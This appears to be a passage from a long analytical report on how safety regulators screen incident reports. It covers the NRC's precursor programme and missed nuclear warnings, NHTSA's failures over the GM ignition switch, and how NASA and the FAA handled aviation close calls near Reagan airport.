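There is a case for using different thresholds, because reactors trip fairly often and the NRC already knows roughly how dangerous a trip is at each plant. It wants to find the trips that were worse than a known bad one. But trips must be more dangerous to count at a plant where losing feedwater and the condenser carries a higher risk. The threshold for broken equipment is the same everywhere. Later in 2024, Waterford had a diesel generator out of action for 94 days, and the programme listed this as a precursor based on a preliminary inspection finding of more than 1 in a million, whereas a trip at the same plant would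 have needed 18 in a million.

The estimates are also too imprecise to settle cases near the threshold. In 2019 a leak at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina led operators to carry out a controlled shutdown of the reactor. The report met none of the screening criteria, but staff analysed it as a training exercise because the failure was rare and had attracted attention. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2019 Annual Report* (2020), the CCDP was 13.7 in a million and the plant's threshold was 14.2 in a million. That difference of about 4% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the probabilities used in such models. Most of the models also leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to consider these separately.

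If an event is labeled a precursor, the NRC sends its analysis to the plant so that the staff there can learn from it. For an event like the Waterford fire, the NRC publishes a paragraph in an appendix instead.

### How many reports get a risk analysis

*Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program 2021 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2022) mentions that the programme was looking for other sources of data because plants were filing fewer LERs about failures that they had reported in the past. The problem looked serious two years later, when *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024) listed five precursors, only one of which had an LER.

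| Year | LERs | Set aside at first step | Passed to an analyst | Precursors with an LER | Precursors without an LER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 253 | 215 (85%) | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| 2019 | 218 | 183 (84%) | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 135 | 104 (77%) | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 138 | 119 (86%) | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 165 | 141 (85%) | 24 | 9 | 1 |

One LER can cover two reactors at the same site, and the programme counts a precursor for each. In 2024, eight LERs produced nine precursors. Some of the figures were preliminary when the NRC published them.

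All six precursors without an LER involved emergency diesel generators. A plant normally has more than one of these, so a single failure does not usually require an LER. Without LERs, these events never reached INL's screening, so no selection criteria could have caught them. Inspectors and other NRC staff found them in other ways.

In 2018, analysts looked at 38 of the 253 LERs, or 15%. They set most of these aside after a simple calculation or a short argument, or accepted the inspectors' rating. Only five, or 2% of all LERs, got a detailed risk analysis. A similar share of condition reports got a root cause analysis at most of the sites NEI visited in 2000, although LERs are already a small selection of more serious events.

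The share of reports sent to the analysts that turn out to be precursors varies widely. It was two of 35 in 2019 and eight of 24 in 2024. This increase doesn't show that INL became better at screening, because dangerous events may have been more common in 2024, and neither figure includes precursors among the reports that the laboratory set aside.

The number of precursors is also a poor measure of how much risk the programme finds. It identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and Hunter attributes about 65% of their total risk to two of them, both losses of offsite power. A screener who missed one of those two would have missed more risk than one who missed twenty typical precursors, but would have had much higher recall, because recall counts every report equally.

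### Other ways for an event to get attention

The NRC's operating experience clearinghouse, a team from several offices, also sees every LER, including those that INL sets aside. The NRC's *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019) describes how the clearinghouse works. The team also collects the urgent notifications that plants send soon after an event, notices of defective parts, inspection findings, foreign reports and news from daily calls with the regional offices. In 2019 it met up to three times a week.

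The clearinghouse sorts items into two levels. Level 1 is for items that do not seem important to safety or relevant to other plants. Staff email a summary of these, usually to specialists in the subject. Level 2 items may be important or may affect other plants, and the team can assign someone to gather more information and follow the issue through. A core damage probability of 1 in a million is one of the criteria for Level 2, but the team can also choose an item because, for example, the same defective part may be in use elsewhere. The precursor programme would not select a report for that reason alone.

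If the clearinghouse team does not have enough information to decide on a report, it puts the report in Level 1, marks it "continue to follow" and screens it again when more information is available, such as the plant's root cause analysis. Groups of specialists also periodically search the LERs and other records in their field for themes that recur across events.

The team may also leave an item at Level 1 because another part of the NRC is already dealing with it. This avoids duplicate work, but is safe only if the other programme examines the same question and completes its work.

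The precursor programme's manager takes part in the clearinghouse meetings and checks whether INL has passed on the LERs that meet its criteria. In 2018, this check and the analysts' searches for overlapping faults caught four LERs that INL had wrongly set aside.

Inspections are the second route. All five precursors in 2023 and eight of the ten in 2024 came from inspection findings.

The third route is a rapid risk assessment, which NRC staff do within several days of hearing about an event to help decide how large an inspection to carry out. They have less information than the precursor analysts, who may work on an event for months.

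The annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2021 compare the results of all three programmes for eight precursors. The inspectors had not done a detailed risk evaluation of any of them. This partly reflects how the NRC chose the eight, since precursor analysts do their own analysis mainly when they cannot use the inspectors' result. Four had a rapid assessment, which gave estimates of the right order of magnitude but sometimes low. For a trip at Davis-Besse in 2021, the rapid estimate was 1 in a million and the later one 3 in a million. For a failed generator at the same plant, the rapid estimate was 0.7 to 5 in a million and the later one 9 in a million.

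Only the precursor programme estimated the risk of the other four events. They include by far the most dangerous of the eight, the loss of offsite power at Waterford during Hurricane Ida in August 2021, for which Hunter gives a CCDP of 500 in a million. The inspectors found no failing by the plant, so they had nothing to rate, and nobody did a rapid assessment.

### The proposal to end the programme

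Four years before the hurricane, the NRC had considered closing its programme to search for precursors. It was looking for work that it could drop or do with fewer people, and a committee asked a team to review the programme. In March 2017 the team recommended ending it and finding ways for other programmes to serve its purpose.

The committee's members disagreed about this, and two senior officials reviewed the question again. They decided to keep the programme because it identified the significance of complex events, tracked the condition of the industry as a whole and let the NRC check whether its regulation was working. It also informed plants and the public about events. However, they admitted that other parts of the NRC had not used its results to make decisions, which is a serious criticism of a safety programme. They therefore asked for cheaper and faster analyses, and for ways to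 use the results elsewhere in the agency.

Two managers then looked for savings. In 2016, INL had referred 63 LERs for detailed analysis, and analysts had ruled out 52 of them as precursors without that analysis. The managers thought the first screening might be letting through too many reports. They recommended studying the LERs that INL had selected and analysts had later dropped. They also wanted to give the work to a smaller group of experienced analysts instead of spreading it among five or six people.

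By itself, 52 out of 63 is weak evidence that the criteria were too broad. A first screening should let through many false alarms if they can be dismissed quickly, as some can. For example, the analyst who assessed the Waterford transformer fire received the report on 1 July 2024 and finished on 3 July. Missing a precursor may do far more harm than reviewing a false alarm. To judge whether the criteria are too broad, the NRC would also need to know how many important reports a narrower set would miss, and a study of false alarms can answer only part of that question.

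The managers expected the programme to keep doing 8 to 12 detailed analyses a year. They estimated that more efficient screening would save a fraction of one post, but that training and better communication would use up the same amount of staff time. They also rejected moving the programme to the office that regulates reactors, partly to keep it independent of licensing.

In July 2018, NRC and INL staff revised the criteria to set aside as many LERs as possible at the first step without losing any potential precursors. Two changes narrowed the criteria. Losses of main feedwater no longer counted as core damage initiators if the crew could restore the supply, and the minimum for a plant's own risk estimate rose from 0.01 in a million to 1 in a million. A third change broadened the criteria by including the loss of a single train in the wording on failed equipment. The old wording focused on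 the failure of a whole safety function, so reviewers could set aside single-train losses too early.

The revision had little visible effect on the share of reports set aside, which was 82% in 2016, 85% in 2017 and 84% in 2019. Analysts received far fewer reports in 2019 (35) than in 2016 (62 or 63), mainly because the number of LERs fell from 352 to 218. If INL had passed on the same share in 2019 as in 2016, the analysts would have received about 38.

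The NRC had changed the criteria again by 2024. A shutdown now also counted as complicated if certain safety equipment was out of service for testing or maintenance, which brings in more reports. The permission to leave out short failures that do not look risky was also new, and it reduces the number of reports selected.

The programme is still running. The NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, updated in July 2025, describes the same process and thresholds, and the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* on 16 June 2026.

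## What nuclear screening has missed

Nuclear plants and the NRC have lost important warnings in several ways. Sometimes a reader understood the danger but nobody acted on the warning. In other cases each sign looked routine by itself, the reviewers were answering a different question, or there was no report to review. Better screening criteria would have helped in only some of these cases.

### A warning that never reached the operators

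In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let water escape from the reactor's cooling system. The gauge that the operators relied on showed the water level rising, so they turned off the emergency cooling. By luck, no serious accident followed. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, realised that the same mistake could be very dangerous in other circumstances and wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clear instructions.

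Thirteen months after the memo, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also failed to keep the emergency cooling on, and the reactor suffered severe damage. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the cooling running. The commission expected the radiation to have a negligible effect on physical health, but it estimated the accident's cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. It found that the memo had led to no new instructions.

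Devanney gives names and dates in *A Little Background*, though it is a blog post plainly unsympathetic to the company's managers. In his account, an engineer called Joe Kelly sent round a polite memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company tell its customers about the event. Someone in the department responsible for operator training replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. Bert Dunn, the head of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo in February 1978, probably the one the commission describes.

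The engineers had picked out the right event and understood it, so better screening would not have helped. The warning was lost between the department that understood the hazard and the department that wrote the instructions. It might have helped to require a written answer to such memos and to have a manager above both departments settle disagreements. The commission found the same weakness elsewhere in the industry and at the NRC. People often raised important safety issues and studied them to some extent, but did not follow them through.

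Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company had not told its customers. Operators at a plant where this had happened once could easily have thought it was an isolated fault. Similarly, the airline whose crew narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles in 1974 did not share its warning with other airlines.

The industry's priorities made such events easy to dismiss. Engineers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, and believed that if a plant could survive this, they didn't need to worry about smaller leaks. A screener who shared this belief would have ranked a stuck valve low, however carefully they read the report. But small failures are much more common, and they develop slowly enough that operators have time to make them worse.

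The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had also disregarded earlier warnings. *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (Ader, Barker and colleagues, 2003) describes how in 1975 the agency dismantled its office for evaluating event reports. Plants kept sending an enormous amount of data, but the NRC had no systematic way to evaluate it. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1978, but the accident happened before the NRC could respond. The agency approved a new office for this work in July 1979, according to the NRC's *Task I.E*, a record of measures taken after the accident.

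### Signs that looked routine one at a time

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid above the fuel. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, so when it leaks and evaporates, it leaves deposits that can corrode carbon steel. A worker who finds one deposit may reasonably treat it as a cleaning job. Recurring deposits are a sign of a continuing leak, but someone has to consider the reports together to notice the pattern.

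The NRC already knew about the hazard of boric acid corrosion. It had written to plants about it in March 1988 and had developed a procedure for inspecting their response. But it did not carry out this inspection at Davis-Besse, and its staff did not confirm that the plant's programme for controlling the corrosion was effective. Many NRC employees told Ader and colleagues that the agency's work on operating experience generally "stops on dissemination".

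Ader's task force investigated the NRC's use of operating experience, so its findings concern the regulator, not how the plant's own committee ranked each deposit. In 1999, the NRC had closed the office it created after Three Mile Island and divided that office's work between two others. At about the same time, NRC staff recommended that headquarters stop its dedicated screening of LERs, because the screening had found few significant problems that the agency did not learn about in other ways. Project managers and regional staff were to review the reports instead.

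The task force found in interviews that many of the project managers did not know they were supposed to look for problems that might affect other plants. The regional staff concentrated on whether a report was accurate and what it meant for that site. Analysts in the precursor programme looked for individual events with a high risk of core damage. No group was assigned to read all the LERs and inspection reports to find problems developing across the industry.

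People read many of these reports for other purposes, so it would be misleading to call them unread or set aside. A programme could claim that staff had read every report even if nobody was looking for patterns.

There were also few people to study any patterns that emerged. The group responsible for long-term safety studies was completing about one a year. The task force checked five recent reports from the research office and found no specific recommendations in them. The research staff had stopped making recommendations after others complained that this was the licensing staff's job, and the licensing staff had no formal process for acting on reports that lacked recommendations.

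Even a promising lead could stall when NRC staff lacked the information to judge its importance. A manufacturer reported a possible defect in its pressure transmitters and listed the companies that had bought them. How much the defect mattered depended on where each plant had installed them, which the manufacturer did not know. NRC staff struggled to get this information from the plants because they could not yet show that the problem was important. They eventually got enough information to close the case by talking to regional managers and learning that an industry body had already notified the plants.

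It is less clear that any of this caused the failure at Davis-Besse. Headquarters could have screened every LER and still missed the corrosion if the plant did not recognise and report it. Checking the plant's programme against the 1988 warning seems more likely to have worked, because an inspector would have had a reason to look at the deposits themselves. An earlier NRC task force on Davis-Besse thought that reports from foreign plants might also have changed the outcome.

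The case for dropping the dedicated screening was weak even at the time. One unique finding in ten years may still justify the work of reviewing. By 2003, LERs had also fallen from more than 2,000 a year to fewer than 400, so reading them all no longer took much time. Ader and colleagues recommended a central clearinghouse, and the NRC now has one that receives every LER.

### Rating the plant's failings instead of the danger

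NRC inspectors' ratings can be very different from precursor analysts' estimates, because inspectors rate the significance of what a plant did wrong, while analysts estimate how dangerous an event was, whether or not anyone was to blame.

In December 2017, a transformer failed at the Clinton plant in Illinois and cut off compressed air to equipment in the containment building, so operators had to shut down the reactor. Inspectors found that the plant had not taken a step meant to prevent a repeat of a similar transformer failure in 2013, and had not followed its procedures for classifying three transformers as critical equipment. They rated both failings Green, the lowest level, without a detailed risk evaluation. The precursor analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 8 in a million.

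The NRC compared the results for Clinton with those for two other events, and Hunter describes a similar case at Sequoyah in Tennessee.

| Plant | What failed | What inspectors found | Analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 2017 | Transformer | Two Green findings | 8 in a million |
| Oyster Creek, 2017 | Diesel generator, for 198 days | No failing by the plant | 6 in a million |
| Peach Bottom 3, 2018 | Backup cooling system, for 48 days | No failing by the plant | 3 in a million |
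| Sequoyah 1 and 2, 2023 | Diesel generator | A minor violation that they could not directly link to the failure | 10 and 5 in a million |

At Oyster Creek, staff discovered a broken electrical connector when the generator failed a test. At Peach Bottom, the cause was a faulty pressure switch. Broken equipment endangers the reactor just as much when no one has done anything an inspector would call a failing.

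The Sequoyah case nearly ended without a risk estimate. The NRC at first thought that the plant was at fault and that the failing was more serious than Green. After reviewing the plant's own evaluation, it decided that there was no failing to rate, so the inspectors' risk evaluation ended before it was final. The precursor analysts therefore did their own analysis, and the generator failure counted as a precursor at both reactors.

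The gap can be much larger for more dangerous events. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia. A backup feedwater pump was out of service for testing, and then a diesel generator failed. The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at one of the reactors at 300 in a million. Inspectors, who could not hold the plant responsible for the earthquake, rated its poor generator maintenance procedures White, which means 1 to 10 in a million.

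In 2012, the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas lost outside power. It had lost one transformer because contractors had not put insulating sleeves on some of the wires. Inspectors assessed only the loss of that transformer and rated it Yellow, which means a core damage risk of 10 to 100 in a million. The analysts assessed the whole loss of outside power and calculated a risk of 500 in a million.

The inspectors' ratings were not mistakes. The NRC needs to know how serious a plant's failings are to decide how to respond to them, and penalising a plant for bad weather would be unfair. But a Green rating for the failings behind an event does not show that the event was harmless.

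Clinton had also decided what to do after the transformer failure in 2013 but did not do it. Of the 90 precursors that involved degraded equipment between 2009 and 2018, the NRC attributed 21 to an ineffective corrective action programme. This category can include problems that a plant ranked too low as well as repairs that it never made, so 21 is not a count of screening errors.

### Missing reports and overlapping faults

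The diesel generator at Waterford that was out of action for 94 days in 2024 failed during a 24-hour test on 7 October. The plant did not submit a licensee event report (LER), so the precursor programme's analysts learned of the fault only from an inspection.

Generator failures are a growing part of the programme's work. Hunter counts 16 generator precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the highest number for any three years in the programme's history, although the ten-year trend is not statistically significant. Waterford was the only generator precursor without an LER in 2024, compared with four in 2023.

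Screening can also miss a risk that becomes apparent only when separate reports are connected. When a transformer caught fire at Waterford in March 2024, a diesel generator had to supply half of the plant's safety equipment. The fire could have been much more dangerous if it had happened later that year, while the faulty generator was out of action.

In 1993, a diesel generator and a backup feedwater pump failed at the South Texas nuclear plant while another generator was out of service for planned maintenance. A screener looking only at reports of faults could have missed part of the danger, because planned maintenance is not a fault.

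Peach Bottom may be a more recent example. The cooling system failure there is dated 22 April 2018, when the system had been unavailable for 48 days. The NRC also lists a faulty diesel generator at the plant, dated 3 June 2018, which had been unavailable for 196 days. If both periods ended on the dates given, the faults overlapped for the whole 48 days. The cooling system uses a steam-driven pump, so it is especially valuable when the generators do not work. The NRC lists the two faults as separate precursors, one based on its own analysis and the other on an inspection finding. Adding the two risk estimates would understate the combined risk unless one of them already included the other fault.

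Analysts have to search for overlaps, but the known cases are only those that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many others were missed.

### Dangers outside the programme

The precursor programme rightly excludes some serious problems because they do not affect the risk of core damage. In 2024, for instance, inspectors gave Millstone a White finding for a security problem, and the programme did not count it.

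Containment is a more difficult case because a measure that stops at core damage doesn't count how much radiation escapes. The core at Three Mile Island was badly damaged, but most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. The accident would get the same score if the containment had failed and the radiation had escaped. At Prairie Island, the switches would have kept the containment spray pumps from starting automatically. That did not make core damage more likely, but it could have mattered a great deal if core damage had occurred.

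The programme does not need to measure every risk, but when it sets a report aside as out of scope, somebody else has to assess the risk it did not measure. Otherwise, people may read "not a precursor" as a judgement that the problem is unimportant.

### What other checks recovered

The NRC still caught most of these recent events by other means. At Clinton, a rapid assessment had already put the risk at 4 to 9 in a million, which led to a special inspection. INL selected the LERs from Oyster Creek and Peach Bottom even though inspectors had no failings to rate. At Waterford, inspectors found a fault that had no LER.

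INL's screening had missed the four LERs that other checks recovered in 2018 because of a misreading or unclear coding guidance. Analysts studied the four in detail and found that none was a precursor. This is encouraging, but these were only the errors that other staff happened to notice, so they can't replace an audit sample.

Overlapping checks work best when they address different questions or use different sources. If two committees believed that only large pipe breaks mattered, the second would probably repeat the first one's mistake. Inspectors and precursor analysts tend to miss different things, so each can catch problems that the other overlooks.

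Treating overlap as waste is therefore risky. NRC reviews in 1994 and 1998 both recommended removing unnecessary duplication. After the damage at Davis-Besse in 2002, a task force noted that the agency had reduced or ended several programmes without systematically assessing the effect. Ader and colleagues also warned against excessive redundancy, which is reasonable because every extra check takes time that could go to studying a report in depth. But it is hard to tell which checks would find something that no other check would.

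### A few misses matter much more than the rest

Two losses of offsite power accounted for about 65% of the risk from precursors between 2015 and 2024. Their average risk was about 67 times the average for the other 72 precursors.

The earlier figures are similar. The NRC counted 292 precursors between 1999 and 2018 and attributed about 24% of their total risk to the Davis-Besse damage. Nineteen precursors, including Davis-Besse, accounted for 62%.

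Missing an ordinary precursor therefore matters little compared with missing one of the largest. If reviewers have limited time, it makes sense to spend more of it on reports that might describe a very dangerous event, even if this means missing a few precursors just above the threshold.

An event's estimated risk is not always a good measure of what people could learn from it. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 did little harm. An analyst who assumed that operators would keep the emergency cooling on would probably have given it a low risk score, although the event was evidence against that assumption. Overlooking a minor event can lead to serious harm if people elsewhere repeat an error that a review would have revealed.

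### Hindsight

Accident investigators know which warning mattered because they work backwards from the accident to the memo or deposit that could have led someone to prevent it. The screener had the same warning among many others, most of which were not followed by an accident.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island collected enough material to fill about 300 feet of shelves, from which it could pick out a memo that described almost exactly what later happened. To judge how badly Babcock & Wilcox had screened its warnings, we would also need to know how many equally urgent memos its engineers wrote about dangers that never materialised. If they wrote only two or three, ignoring this one was hard to excuse, but if they wrote hundreds, the company needed a better way to choose among them.

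Acting on every warning would also have had drawbacks. The commission thought the NRC's regulations had become so voluminous and complex that they could make plants less safe. It criticised the control room at Three Mile Island because more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and the operators had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Hundreds of new instructions could likewise have made the important ones harder to pick out.

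Even allowing for hindsight, some people were at fault, because the engineer had explained before the accident what could go wrong and what the company should do about it. If Devanney's account is right, whoever replied to the engineer judged the operators' decision by its harmless result, an error similar to hindsight bias. The company could have checked whether turning off the cooling was safe without waiting for an accident.

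The evidence from Clinton, Oyster Creek, Peach Bottom and Sequoyah is less vulnerable to this bias, because the analysts did not choose events by working back from an accident. The analysts still had more time and information than the people who first assessed the events. In a fair test of a screening decision, another reviewer would see only the information available at the time, with the report mixed in among similar ones that came to nothing, and would choose which reports deserved an in-depth review.

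## Triage of vehicle, aviation and patient safety reports

In 2014, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, received about 330 complaints a day from the public, and one employee did the initial review of all of them. By comparison, US nuclear plants sent the NRC 165 event reports in all of 2024.

### Seconds per complaint

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for vehicles with dangerous faults and can require manufacturers to recall them. After it missed a fatal defect in General Motors cars, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General audited how the defects office chose what to investigate and published its findings in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015).

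The office received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day. The first screener spent roughly half of each day on other duties. If he worked eight hours a day, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint.

He sent about 10% of the complaints to eight advanced screeners, who could contact the driver or inspect a vehicle. Each screener received an average of about four complaints a day. The office also encouraged the screeners to search the remaining 90% for similar problems, but four of them told the auditors that they did not do this consistently.

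The share of complaints that got an in-depth review was probably well below 10%. Three of the advanced screeners relied mainly on the complaints themselves, and four used other sources only occasionally. For complaints received in the last quarter of 2013, the screeners gave no justification for about 57% of their decisions not to pursue a complaint further.

The first screener had no formal criteria. By informal agreement, he forwarded most complaints about seat belts and about air bags that had failed to deploy. He favoured sudden failures and gave lower priority to problems with engines, transmissions and bodywork. He generally set aside problems unlikely to lead to an investigation, such as sharp door edges, and any he thought an existing recall covered.

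These are reasonable rules for somebody with less than a minute per complaint, but they work only if the complaint makes clear what went wrong. The screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part, and that about 25% had too little information to show whether there was a safety problem. On NHTSA's website, drivers had to choose from 18 undefined categories of parts and could not attach a photograph or police report.

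Nobody regularly checked his decisions, and his division chief called his own oversight "minimal". At the NRC, by contrast, colleagues check even the analysts' quick decisions.

Manufacturers also had to send NHTSA reports, including all claims of death or injury, but these were unreliable too. The reports used 24 codes for vehicles that might have more than 15,000 components. According to NHTSA staff, some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" and used phrases such as "strange odor" instead. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA employees asked the company about inconsistencies, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

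### The ignition switch

In February 2014, GM began recalling cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The recall grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models in the eleven years before the recall. Many must have been about other faults, but some described the defect well. In September 2003, a Saturn Ion driver reported that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under "Unknown or Other" and headlight switches.

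GM's own reports were just as scattered. When a GM employee's knee hit the key holder in a Chevrolet Cobalt and the car stalled, the company coded the report under engines. It coded a similar report about another model under electrical faults, and it used the steering code for a bulletin to dealers about keys turning by accident. An analyst who counted reports by code would have seen a few unrelated problems.

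In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper was reconstructing a fatal crash in which a 2005 Cobalt had hit some trees and its air bags had not deployed. The ignition switch appeared to have been in the "accessory" position. The trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about the ignition switches of 2005 Cobalts turning off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned by accident and that this had prevented the air bags from deploying.

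GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007. Two employees at the defects office reviewed it, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One of them, an air bag investigator, noticed that the car's data recorder showed the switch in the "accessory" position, but he blamed the long delay between the first and final impacts. NHTSA's own crash investigators had also suggested the switch as a possible cause. They told the auditors they had submitted their report to the office in April 2007, but the office said its staff did not review it.

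The auditors already knew what the defect was, so they could find the right complaints more easily than the screeners could. But the trooper found those complaints seven years before the recall, using only NHTSA's website and the evidence from one crash.

In November 2007, the office considered a proposal to investigate air bags that had failed to deploy in the Cobalt and the Ion. The proposal listed 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned it down without recording why. According to staff, its members thought the air bags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The air bag investigator also argued that these cars had about the same rate of such complaints as similar models.

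That comparison could show whether the Cobalt was worse than other cars, but not whether it had a defect that GM could fix. The panel wanted someone to keep watching the problem, and the office gave this job to the screener who had written the proposal. The screener left in 2008 and nobody took over.

Some later reports went unread because the office's software could not process .docx files, the format GM started using for most of its documents in 2012. Before the recall, staff read one of 13 reports about Cobalt air bags that may have involved the switch, and they did not notice the software problem until afterwards. They could have caught it by comparing the number of files received with the number processed.

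But reading more reports would not have been enough. In 2013 the office began requiring advanced screeners to record their reasons for setting complaints aside. Between then and the recall, it received 926 complaints about the recalled models, and the first screener forwarded 27 (3%). Picking 10% at random would have forwarded about 93. Many of the complaints may have described trivial faults, so this does not prove that he did worse than chance, but it is a poor result for cars with a fatal defect.

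Eleven of the 27 included allegations that the front air bags had failed to deploy. The advanced screeners set all eleven aside, noting "minimal hazard" or "no actionable trend indicated". The office's staff needed technical knowledge more than extra time. The three screeners who handled air bag complaints had no training in air bags, and staff did not fully understand when the bags in these cars were supposed to deploy.

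### Investigating only likely recalls

Managers could reject even a well-supported proposal because they preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall. One chief thought the office might lose credibility with manufacturers if it repeatedly opened investigations that ended without one. Partly for this reason, the office declined a 2013 proposal to investigate headlamp failures, which was supported by about 400 complaints.

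About 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, but that figure doesn't cover the proposals that the office declined. If the office investigated only when the chance of a recall was high, it probably turned down some cases with a 30% chance, which is enough to justify an investigation when the possible defect could kill people.

The preference also affected what screeners proposed. One told the auditors that he used his "gut feeling" to judge the office's "appetite" for an issue. Another did not propose investigating a car whose hood could fly open on the road, because earlier proposals about hood latches had not led to investigations. Auditors cannot easily count such decisions, because there is no rejected proposal to find. In 2013, the office rejected 32 of 56 light-vehicle proposals and documented its reasons for only 14 of those rejections.

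The auditors recommended supervisory reviews, quality control for complaint screening and regular tests of the office's statistical methods. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the office had written a training plan in response to a 2011 audit but had still not carried it out. These findings are a decade old, and the office may work quite differently now.

### How NASA turns reports into alerts

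NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, more than NHTSA's defects office received in 2014, but it screens them more carefully. Two analysts read each report. NASA recruits them from among experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, so they are more likely than NHTSA's screeners to understand the equipment and procedures involved. By old estimates, at most a fifth of the reports then get full processing.

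After the first reading, NASA can send an Alert Bulletin if the problem is urgent or a For Your Information notice if it is less urgent. NASA also discusses some of these alerts in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. It reported discussing about 36 items a year with the FAA and the accident investigators (NASA, 2021).

Very few reports lead to an alert. According to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023), NASA's reporting system was on course to issue about 243 alerts that year, roughly one for every 440 reports.

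NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, and most of its alerts have gone unanswered. NASA (2016) counted 2,212 alerts and 939 responses (42%) in the ten years to 2015. Some recipients who did not reply may have fixed the problem anyway, and a reply does not always mean that there was much to fix. In 2023, for example, NASA sent a notice about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport, and the FAA replied that a ramp controller had simply given a crew the wrong instructions. Another notice that year led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft circling while they wait near a radio beacon.

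A quarter of the alerts NASA issued from 2014 to 2023 were about the condition and upkeep of airports, and 19% were about aircraft systems. Alerts work well for problems like a faded marking or a wrong chart, because an analyst can recognise the hazard from one report and a single organisation can usually fix it. The danger near Washington's Reagan airport was harder to recognise because its signs were close calls that had ended safely, and the reports were in several databases.

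### Close calls near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route that passed under the runway's approach path. A helicopter flying at that part of the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the river's eastern shoreline would have had only about 75 feet between it and a landing airliner.

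The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, searched earlier reports for close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these results:

| Reporting system | Period | Close calls | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
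| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| NASA's public database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Different systems may have recorded the same events, so the rows can't be added together. The pilots' reports alone describe more than one close call a month.

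They were also easy to overlook. The pilots' 85 reports were among 16,116 about the airport, so someone reading them all in order would have found a close call with a helicopter about once every 190 reports, or once every three weeks. Among the controllers' mandatory reports, about one in 1,900 described such a close call.

NASA had fully processed the 33 reports in its public database and had probably received others that it set aside. In one report from April 2024, an airline captain described an alarm during the approach to runway 19, caused by a helicopter about 300 feet below the plane. Air traffic control had not warned the crew. The captain suggested better separation between airliners and the helicopters that flew along the river. NASA's screening worked in this case, and anyone could read the captain's suggestion, but the danger remained.

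Radar records showed many more encounters. From October 2021 to December 2024, commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 210 of these encounters, they were less than 600 feet apart horizontally. Some of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine, because controllers often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. The counts do not show in which encounters controllers had done this.

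### Why the records did not lead to action

The FAA used a computer system to pick out risky encounters from radar data. It calculated a risk index from how close two aircraft were, how close they were likely to get and how fast they were converging, and sent the highest-risk cases to reviewers. From June 2022 to May 2025, a period that includes a few months after the midair collision near DCA, it sent them 874 cases from the area around the airport. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the reviewers classified none of these as near midair collisions.

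The aviation reviewers had concentrated on whether pilots and controllers had followed the rules, so they could miss dangerous events in which nobody had broken one. For example, a helicopter pilot who had promised to keep an airliner in sight might have broken no rule by passing very close to it. NRC inspectors could also overlook danger when they rated a plant's failings instead, but other NRC analysts estimated the risk separately.

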